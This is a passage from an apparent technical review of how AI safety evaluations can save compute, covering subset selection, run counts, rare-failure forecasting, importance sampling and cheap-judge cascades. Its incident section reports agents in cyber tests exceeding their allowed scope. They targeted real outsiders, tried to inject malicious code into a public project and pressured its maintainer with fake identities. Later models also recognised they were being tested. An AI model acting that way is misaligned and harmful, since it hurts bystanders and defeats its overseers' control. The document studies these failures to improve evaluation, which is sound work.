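Ndzomga also recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, and suggests watching for a sudden rise in pass rates on the remaining tasks. This should work for an agent that has become stronger in general, but probably not for one that has learned a single new kind of attack.

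Statistical selection can also drop whole subjects. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) examined two small versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. tinyBenchmarks, which has 100 items, covered 46 subjects, and metabench covered 37. The researchers argue that choosing the items on which models differ most can bias an evaluation. Their own method chooses items that activate as many different neurons in a model as possible, without looking at which answers are correct, and its subset covered all 57 subjects. But that subset had 2,082 items, so at least part of the improvement may come from its size. A safety benchmark shortened by statistical selection could similarly omit whole kinds of harm.

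Some methods avoid unusual items on purpose. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) group coding tasks by whether earlier runs solved them, then choose the tasks in each group on which the agent behaved most typically. They criticise random sampling because a small sample may contain too many rare edge cases. They want to estimate an agent's overall success rate after each update, and with 10% of the tasks they kept the median error below 5%. An evaluator looking for rare harmful behaviour would want more of the edge cases.

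### A selector that tries to preserve risks

In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) tried to build a subset that preserves more than the models' ranking. Their benchmark has 120 scripted items for agents that store information between sessions, with 24 items for each of five risks. These risks include revealing one user's information to another and continuing to use information after the user has revoked it. The researchers ran five models on every item, then compared several ways of choosing a subset of 24 items, or 20% of the benchmark.

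| How the 24 items were chosen | Failures kept | High-risk models found | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 60% | 0.73 |
| At random within each risk | 18% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Most disagreement between models | 29% | 100% | 0.975 |
| Selector built to preserve risks | 32% | 100% | 0.975 |

The selector adds one item at a time, choosing the one that most increases the sum of three measures: agreement with the full ranking, the share of risks covered and the share of high-risk models found. It found every high-risk model, but its subset left out more than two thirds of the observed failures.

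In this study, "high-risk" means only the two models with the lowest pass rates out of five, so finding them is part of getting the ranking right. It is therefore unsurprising that simply selecting the items with the most disagreement also found both. But disagreement is a poor guide to which items produce the most failures, because an item that all five models fail doesn't help separate them.

Random selection within each risk identified fewer high-risk models than a plain random draw. This is hard to explain, because a plain draw of 24 items also contains about five per risk on average. With only five models, the difference may be due to chance. All five were small, with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and about a third of the runs failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a subset preserves rare failures.

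Another test by Jiang and colleagues better indicates how the selector might work for a new model. They set aside the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and chose 24 items using only the other four models. The subset covered all five risks, but 20 of its items were about conflicting memories and each other risk had only one. On the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed 23 of the 24 items about leaking information (under a scoring rule that also counts refusals as failures). An evaluator using the subset would have seen only one such item. The model's average score was 81% on the subset and 78% on the full benchmark, so its weakest area had little effect on the result. Jiang and colleagues present this test only as a proof of concept and plan a more balanced selector.

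### Spending the savings on more kinds of risk

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that smaller tests free up money for broader coverage, which matters because a thorough safety evaluation usually needs several benchmarks. An evaluator who can afford 6,000 runs could use nearly all of them on AIR-Bench or run 200 items from each of 30 benchmarks. If some of those benchmarks test prompt injection or tool misuse, the evaluator may find failures that no AIR-Bench prompt would reveal.

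This is a good argument for using fewer items per benchmark, but they don't have to be chosen adaptively. An evaluator who chose them adaptively would test for new kinds of risk but skip the items for each risk that earlier models usually passed.

The savings also depend on the kind of test. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100, or about $3.50 per model, to collect roughly 370,000 answers from 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP. Both are multiple-choice tests that need no judge, so shrinking them saves almost no money. The savings would be largest on tests of agents, which the study did not include.

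An evaluator can cover all 314 of AIR-Bench's categories by running one random item from each, which is 5.5% of the full benchmark. This would catch a model that fails on every item in a category, but could easily miss one that fails on only two or three of the category's 18 items. A random 20% of the benchmark has about a 98% chance of including at least one item from any given category of that size. The evaluator can still use adaptive selection to rank models, but not to conclude that failures are absent.

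Using the subset and the full benchmark at different stages also helps. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026, *Claw-SWE-Bench*) offer an 80-item version of their 350-item coding benchmark, with fixed quotas for programming languages and difficulty levels. It covers 38 of the 43 software projects and costs about a quarter as much to run. They recommend it for quick checks during development and the full benchmark for final reporting. Ling and colleagues likewise say that researchers often still need full results for formal reports, and they warn that newer models may respond differently from the older ones used to choose the subset. Safety tests before release always carry this risk, because the model being tested was not used to choose the items.

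Evaluators can also choose items to find more failures. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of simple arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. The errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers' program starts with random versions, then samples more often from versions that resemble those the model got wrong, and finally corrects the error rate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, random sampling would have needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate. The method also showed that two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had error rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

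A similar search could direct a safety evaluator's runs towards the prompts on which a model is most likely to fail. But the program learns only from errors that have already occurred, so it keeps sampling at random if a harmful behaviour has not yet appeared in any run. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem with too few errors for a reliable estimate.

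## Too few runs to see a rare failure

Making fewer runs is the simplest way to save compute, but it also makes an evaluator less likely to see a rare failure.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To measure the models' maximum capability, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and nine used Mythos 5, which matches the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code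 into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

The institute was not testing for this. An agent succeeded if it retrieved the data, so the result did not show whether it had attacked a bystander. The institute noticed only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 with automated scans and by hand. They are also checking older evaluations for similar behaviour they may have missed.

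### What fewer runs would have shown

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. If each run has that chance of containing the behaviour, independently of the others, a single run misses it 79% of the time. Two runs both miss it 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%, of the time. For a failure rate p and n independent runs:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)^n

Five runs would have missed the behaviour 31% of the time, and ten runs about 10% of the time.

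Evaluators often do this few runs. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute averages about five runs per hacking task for recent models. It made ten attempts with Mythos Preview at "The Last Ones", its long simulated cyberattack, and Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of the ten. At that success rate, there is a 17% chance that five attempts would all fail. Having few runs per task matters less for behaviour that could occur on any task, because five runs on each of 100 tasks give it 500 chances to appear.

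The 21% is uncertain. Even with independent runs, nine in 43 is compatible with true rates from about 11% to 35%. Five runs would miss the behaviour 55% of the time at the lower rate and 11% of the time at the higher one. The runs were also not fully independent. In some, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left public.

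Shared causes like these make a small batch less reliable. Suppose half of all runs have a faulty prompt and a 40% failure rate, while the other half have a correct prompt and a 2% rate. The overall rate is still 21%. An evaluator who makes five runs with the faulty prompt misses the behaviour 8% of the time, but one who makes five runs with the correct prompt misses it 90% of the time. The average is 49% instead of 31%. (These rates are invented. UK AISI says that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way with everything they needed to solve the task as intended.)

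### What a result of zero rules out

An evaluator who has seen no failures can turn the formula around and ask how high the failure rate could be. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a result of zero would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent runs with no failures is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. The approximation is poor for very small n. After five runs with no failures, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

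For a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000, the numbers are:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

At the institute's average of around $10 per run, 3,000 runs of a single long cyber task would cost about $30,000.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up on the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, or one run in 300. Claude Opus 5.5 never did it in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did it in 500.

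With no failures observed, the rule of three gives upper limits on the failure rate of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. These limits hold only if the runs are independent, but the researchers ran each challenge three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. If the challenge alone determined the outcome, the repeats would add no information, and both limits would be 3%. The one failure by Mythos 5.1 is also weak evidence that it is worse than Opus 5.5, because a model with a true failure rate of one in 300 would have no failures in 300 runs 37% of the time.

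These limits apply only to the simulated challenges, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't change that. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate could rise above zero in a setting where the attack is easier.

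### Random sampling and single deterministic runs

Random sampling is unbiased, which means that the average result over many repeated evaluations equals the true rate, but any one evaluation can miss the failure entirely. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and many evaluators each make 100 random runs, about 90% of them will report a rate of zero, 9% will report 1%, and 0.5% will report 2% or more. These results average out to the true rate of 0.1%.

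More random runs make a rare failure easier to see, but repeating a greedy run or returning a cached answer doesn't. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single greedy answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then with 10,000 random attempts per request.

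| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test could not detect any of Llama-3.1-8B's failures on more than 70% of the requests. It also gave Llama and Qwen the same score, although their scores differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 attempts.

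The last column counts requests that led to at least one failure, so 74.0% doesn't mean that Llama usually complies. The figure also depends on the accuracy of a judge that read 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a failure even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false flags were rarer than this, unless the judge made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

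Repeating one wording many times can also miss a failure that a slightly different wording would trigger. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator limited to 1,000 runs would have been much more likely to find the failure by spreading them over the 25 rewordings than by repeating the original question.

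### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

A harmless answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) calculate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the harmful behaviour in response, and use it to predict failures at a much larger scale than the test. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, an evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this chance in a single pass, even if the model never writes the sentence.

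The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

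The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10^−6 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10^−4 for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third of its remaining size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast would therefore be about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000, even if no harmful answer appeared in the test.

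Jones and colleagues tried this on information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how Claude models would behave on up to 90,000 others. In a second experiment, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tested whether the model chose options such as seeking power or resisting shutdown in multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

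The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. A factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error with the line | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful sentence for the riskiest prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability of the key word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
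| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

The line is clearly better, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

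The forecasts were much closer when the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key term. The typical error was then a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for using the highest probability in the small set. But these forecasts reached only 10,000 prompts and needed at least 100 answers per prompt. For an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, that is 100,000 answers, ten times as many as it would take to try each of the 10,000 prompts once. The method saves compute only if the evaluator has token probabilities or extrapolates much further. Jones and colleagues never tested it on more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as it started from, while a deployed model can receive billions of prompts.

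### When the small sample lacks the dangerous kind of prompt

The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and it may be wrong even when they do. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of 2,050 prompts.

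A rare kind of prompt can behave differently from all the others. In another of the paper's experiments, about one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack. A test set of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, so the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one attack, whose score can be far above the line. Fitting the line better will not help if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the attack.

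This may be why the original tests went better. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each substance from a single set of instructions, so those prompts were probably more alike than the ones real users write. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast becomes accurate. That could help a developer, but an outside evaluator has to test the model as it is.

Angell and colleagues report that a related forecast was reliable on their reworded requests. But they used 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%, which is only 2.3 times as many, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

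An evaluator can't easily calculate an elicitation probability for an agent that acts over hundreds of steps, but can count near misses. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the institute's simulated challenges, but in some runs it developed and tested an attack on an outside target. These earlier stages are more common than the final one, so fewer runs may be enough to observe them.

### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

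Searching for a failure often takes less compute than sampling at random until one appears. An evaluator can optimise prompts until the model gives a harmful answer, which may take far fewer runs. If the question is whether a model can be made to explain how to build a chemical weapon, one example may be enough, especially since attackers also search for prompts that work.

But finding an example of a failure doesn't show how often it occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find behaviour too rare to come up in use, and can also miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place. If a search of 3,000 prompts finds nothing, the evaluator can't use the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 0.1%, because the prompts were not a random sample of ordinary use. The institute's follow-up has a similar limit. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of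 the runs in scenarios built to resemble the incident, and took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the original runs, but neither figure measures how often it does so in everyday work.

*Importance sampling* can turn a targeted search into a rate. Wu and Hilton used it in 2024 to estimate how often randomly drawn prompts would make a model produce one particular token under greedy decoding. Angell and colleagues extended the approach to whole answers. They alter the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

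estimated failure rate = average of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model), counting safe answers as zero

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 20% of its attempts, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. At these rates, 500 runs of the altered model would produce about 100 harmful answers, whereas 500 runs of the original would produce none 95% of the time. In the experiments, this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary runs while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs.

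The estimate can still be too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that the original is prone to. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on small models that answer a single question without extended reasoning. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose a method that samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts the remaining runs towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event, and it uses the model's internal activations to identify those answers.

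Such methods are hard to compare fairly because ordinary sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero, and a logarithmic error like the one Jones and colleagues used is then infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a score that stays finite for zero estimates and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Both sampling methods need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. Unless the developer provides that access or runs the test for them, these evaluators have to pay for more ordinary runs or report the upper limit on the failure rate that their few runs allow.

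## Cheap judges that decide what an expensive judge sees

Finding a rare failure can take thousands of runs, and a judge has to grade every one. A *cascade* reduces the cost by having a cheap judge grade all the runs and pass only some of them to an expensive judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12, while 1,000 from Jev cost about $0.04. Jev is a commercial "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

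Their cascade has three steps:

1. Jev grades the item and assigns a probability to each possible verdict. The highest of these is its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, Jev's verdict is final.
3. If it doesn't, GPT-6 grades the item without seeing Jev's answer, and GPT-6's verdict replaces Jev's.

Other cascades use different triggers. Kabir and colleagues escalated the responses on which two cheap judges disagreed. In a flag-then-review cascade, the cheap judge flags apparent failures, the expensive judge reviews the flagged runs, and the rest count as safe. (Anthropic searched its own evaluation transcripts with a two-stage scan.) Every run gets a verdict in all these designs, so coverage can be 100% no matter how many failures the cheap judges miss.

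### Why recall multiplies

*Recall* is the share of real failures that a judge or a whole pipeline catches. Suppose 100 runs contain a failure, and the cheap judge flags 90 of them. If the expensive judge recognises 95% of the failures it sees, it confirms 85.5 on average:

recall of the cascade = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

The expensive judge never sees the ten failures that the cheap judge cleared, so even a perfect expensive judge would raise recall only to 90%. A third judge reviewing the expensive judge's flags could remove more false alarms, but it could not raise recall and might lower it.

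The 95% has to be measured on the failures that reach the second judge. If it comes from a separate test on all failures, multiplying the two rates gives only an estimate. Of 100 failing runs, the second judge's five misses might all be among the ten that the first judge cleared, for a combined recall of 90%, or all among the other 90, for a recall of 85%.

A cascade that escalates by confidence loses fewer failures at the first stage, because uncertain "safe" verdicts still go to the expensive judge. Of 100 failures, the cheap judge might confidently mark 60 as unsafe and 10 as safe, and be unsure about 30. If the expensive judge caught 28.5 of those 30, the cascade would catch 88.5 in total, but it would still miss the 10 that the cheap judge confidently marked safe.

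### How a small loss of accuracy can hide most failures

People who design cascades usually report how much accuracy they lose compared with sending everything to the expensive judge. When failures are rare, this loss can be small even if the cascade misses most of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are failures and the expensive judge would grade every run correctly. A program that marked every run as safe without reading it would be 99% accurate. A cascade that misses 80 of the failures and makes no other mistakes is 99.2% accurate, a loss of 0.8 percentage points, but its recall is 20%, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 1%.

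If half of the 10,000 runs were failures, the same recall of 20% would lower accuracy by 40 points, a drop that would be easy to notice. Many tests of judges have a roughly even split like this, so a small loss of accuracy on them is good evidence that the judge catches most failures. The same small loss is weak evidence when failures are rare in the test material.

Li and colleagues run both judges on a small set of labelled items and choose the most permissive threshold at which the cascade loses no more than two points of accuracy. This rule is reasonable for their tests, in most of which the judge picks the better of two answers. Applied to the 10,000 runs, it would accept a cheap judge that confidently called everything safe, because missing all 100 failures lowers accuracy by only one point.

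They also propose a stricter version, which requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. A sample of 100 labelled runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case this version accepts the useless judge too. Labelling many more runs doesn't help, because the true loss is below two points. Li and colleagues note that an evaluator who knows how serious each kind of error is should set the threshold on that basis instead. In a safety evaluation, that would mean giving a missed failure far more weight than a false alarm.

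### A saving of 70% to 80%

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports that the Jev cascade cut costs by 70% to 80% with less than 2% loss of accuracy. The results that Li and colleagues give in their own paper vary much more:

| Test pairs | Share sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 27% | +1.3 points |
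| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 67% | −0.7 points |
| Both together (1,610) | 31.5% | 41% | +0.9 points |
| Live test on two new sets (570) | 74% | 75.5% | 0.0 points |

Only the RewardBench row has a saving between 70% and 80%. A looser analysis of fact-checking items, which did not fix a threshold in advance, also found a saving of 80%. The two points are the loss the researchers were willing to accept when they chose a threshold. In the main test, the cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes and Jev's confidence was usually low when it was wrong.

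The live test is the most convincing part of the study. Li and colleagues fixed the procedure before making any calls and chose material on which Jev was weak. Jev alone was right on 76% of the pairs and GPT-6 on 90%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy by sending it three quarters of the pairs, which eliminated most of the saving.

The procedure can also fail in ways that barely affect the total score. When the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive judge, their simpler rule picked a permissive threshold from 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. The cascade then gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, which contains hard problems in maths, coding and reasoning. The loss over both sets was about 0.1 points. Mixing many ordinary requests with a few difficult ones could hide a large loss on the difficult ones in the same way.

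Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written. On those pairs, 7.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. However, when the right response was to refuse a harmful request, Jev did about as well as GPT-6 even if the harmful answer was more elaborate. This exception is encouraging for safety work, but telling a refusal from a long answer is fairly easy, and a safety judge often has to decide whether a long answer contains anything dangerous.

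### When both judges make the same mistake

Escalation can repair an error only if the second judge gets the run right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how often this happens. They used 5,003 judgments from nine panels, which are sets of material already graded by people, such as chemistry answers, learner essays and chatbot replies to health questions. They had Jev and three fairly cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade everything, then replayed the recorded verdicts to see how cascades with Jev as the first judge would have done.

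On seven of the nine panels, a cascade that matched the best language model cost between 6.6% and 47.5% as much as that model. On the other two, it cost 78% and 99.8% as much.

The cascades hardly improved accuracy. When the researchers chose thresholds on half the material and tested them on the other half, the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Even with thresholds picked in hindsight, the cascades gained at most 2.7 points with these models as the second judge.

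To find out why, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels that used graded scales. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on those 84 items, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models had erred independently, about 50% would have done so, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct grade. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer in 95% of their verdicts. The pattern was weaker for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, with 86.5% of verdicts repeating the wrong answer against an expected 48%.

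Some of these may not be real errors, because the judges may share a reading of the criteria that differs from the average grader's. Where several people had graded the material, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The 96% is therefore less alarming as a measure of how often judges are plainly wrong, but an evaluator who trusts the human grades still can't recover those grades by escalating cases to the expensive judge.

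Li and colleagues found much less overlap on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. A model can work out the answers to many of those pairs by reasoning for longer, and Jev doesn't write out any reasoning. Safety grading could resemble either case. More reasoning can settle whether an exploit would run, while deciding whether a vague answer counts as harmful depends more on how the judge reads the policy.

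A second judge recovers fewer missed failures when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose a cheap judge misses 20 of 100 failures, is confident about 12 of them, and escalates the other eight. A second judge with independent errors and 95% recall would recover seven or eight of those. If it instead repeats six of the cheap judge's eight mistakes, it recovers two. Escalating the 12 confident mistakes as well would hardly help, because a judge that repeats 96% of them would probably recover one at most.

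Roitman warns that the two judges can share errors, and that a first judge whose accuracy is close to chance has to escalate nearly everything. One such judge escalated between 92% and 100% of the items. The evaluator will notice so many escalations on the bill. Shared errors are harder to notice, especially if the evaluator checks the cascade against the expensive judge's verdicts, because a failure that both judges label safe then counts as a correct result. Both studies avoided this by comparing the judges' verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, and Li and colleagues had a person recheck the disputed labels.

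A cascade may also not be the best use of money. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) compared several ways to make a judge more accurate. Adding a one-sentence criterion for the task and combining several scores gave nearly all of the available improvement, and escalating to a stronger model did not reliably do better at a similar cost.

### Deciding when to stop adding judges

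Evaluators can also save money by asking in advance which judges are worth calling. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, propose a procedure for this:

1. People label a sample of runs, and every candidate judge grades the same sample.
2. Starting with no judges, a program tests how much each one would improve its predictions of the human labels. It measures this as a reduction in the average squared error on part of the sample that it has set aside.
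3. It adds the judge with the largest improvement, provided the improvement is greater than 0.005, and tests the remaining judges again.
4. When no remaining judge improves the predictions by that much, it stops. Future runs go only to the chosen judges.

The program then repeats the search within slices the evaluator has declared, such as one type of request. A judge that helps on only one slice becomes a "specialist" and receives only runs from that slice.

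The safety test used 300 human-labelled responses from the benchmark JailbreakBench and seven candidate judges. The procedure called an average of 2.29 judges per response and reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all seven judges together and 83.5% for the best single judge. These figures are averages over ten random splits of the data, each with about 149 test responses, so the procedure beat the full panel by only about two responses per split. The two-thirds reduction in calls is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.001, which made the procedure stop later, raised accuracy to 86.9% with an average of 3.68 calls per response.

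A judge that helps only on rare cases will usually fail this test, because the program averages the improvement over all runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 100 failures, suppose the judges chosen so far miss 40 failures, all involving malware. A specialist that caught all 40 would reduce the average squared error by about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.004, which is below the 0.005 threshold, so the program would leave it out. If the 10,000 runs had 50 failures or fewer, even a perfect judge would improve the predictions by less than 0.005, and the program would stop before choosing any judge.

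Declaring a slice can solve this. If the 40 failures fall within a slice of 400 malware requests, the same specialist reduces the error there by about 0.09 and passes easily. But the pipeline has to recognise which runs belong to the slice before calling the specialist, and the evaluator has to think of the slice beforehand, so this doesn't work for kinds of failure that nobody expected.

On JailbreakBench, Zhu and colleagues split the responses into two slices by the verdict of an existing GPT-4 classifier. In four of the ten divisions of the data, the program added specialist judges for the responses that the classifier had called safe, which is where any missed failures would be. No specialist appeared in five or more divisions, so they advise keeping only the one general judge that the program chose consistently, and labelling more examples before adding any specialist. That caution is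 sensible with 300 labels, but the pipeline runs without the specialist until someone does the labelling. The program can also miss judges that are useful only in combination. In three of the ten divisions, a pair of judges would have passed the threshold together after the program had rejected every judge it considered adding individually.

### What remains unknown if only flagged runs get checked

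In a flag-then-review cascade, the number of flags that the expensive judge confirms doesn't show how many failures the cheap judge missed. The expensive judge sees only what the cheap judge flagged, so the cheap judge's recall on the confirmed failures is 100% by definition.

Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*. A patient with an abnormal scan usually gets a biopsy and a patient with a normal scan usually doesn't, so doctors rarely learn about the cancers that the scan missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme for 500 people:

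| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers per biopsy | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 66.7 | 50 |

Counting only the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The correction applies the rate in each column to everyone in that column:

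corrected recall = 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50) = 57%

If the decision to send a run to the expensive judge depends only on the cheap judge's result, the share of checked flags that turn out to be real failures needs no correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains this for medical tests. Recall, the share of real failures that the cheap judge flags, does need correction, and that requires the expensive judge to check some of the runs the cheap judge didn't flag. Without those checks, there is no failure rate to apply to the remaining unflagged runs.

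The checked patients also have to be typical of everyone with the same screening result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, which he was given because software had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction would use his result for the other 220 men, so it would assign cancer to all of them or to none. The paper repeats the usual recommendation to verify a random share of the people who test negative, and an evaluator can do the same with cleared runs.

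Even with random checks, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. One cancer would give 87%, and none would give 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. A cervical cancer study had reported a corrected recall of 100%, and a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Safety evaluators should expect this problem too, because failures are rare among the runs that a good cheap judge clears.

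The correction also assumes the expensive judge is always right. If the expensive judge misses every failure the cheap one missed, it will find nothing in the cleared runs, and the corrected recall will be 100%. Using a weaker check for the cleared runs, such as a keyword search, causes a similar problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes the test being evaluated look more accurate than it is.

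Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which Greenes and Begg found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had a verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

### When a cascade is safe to use

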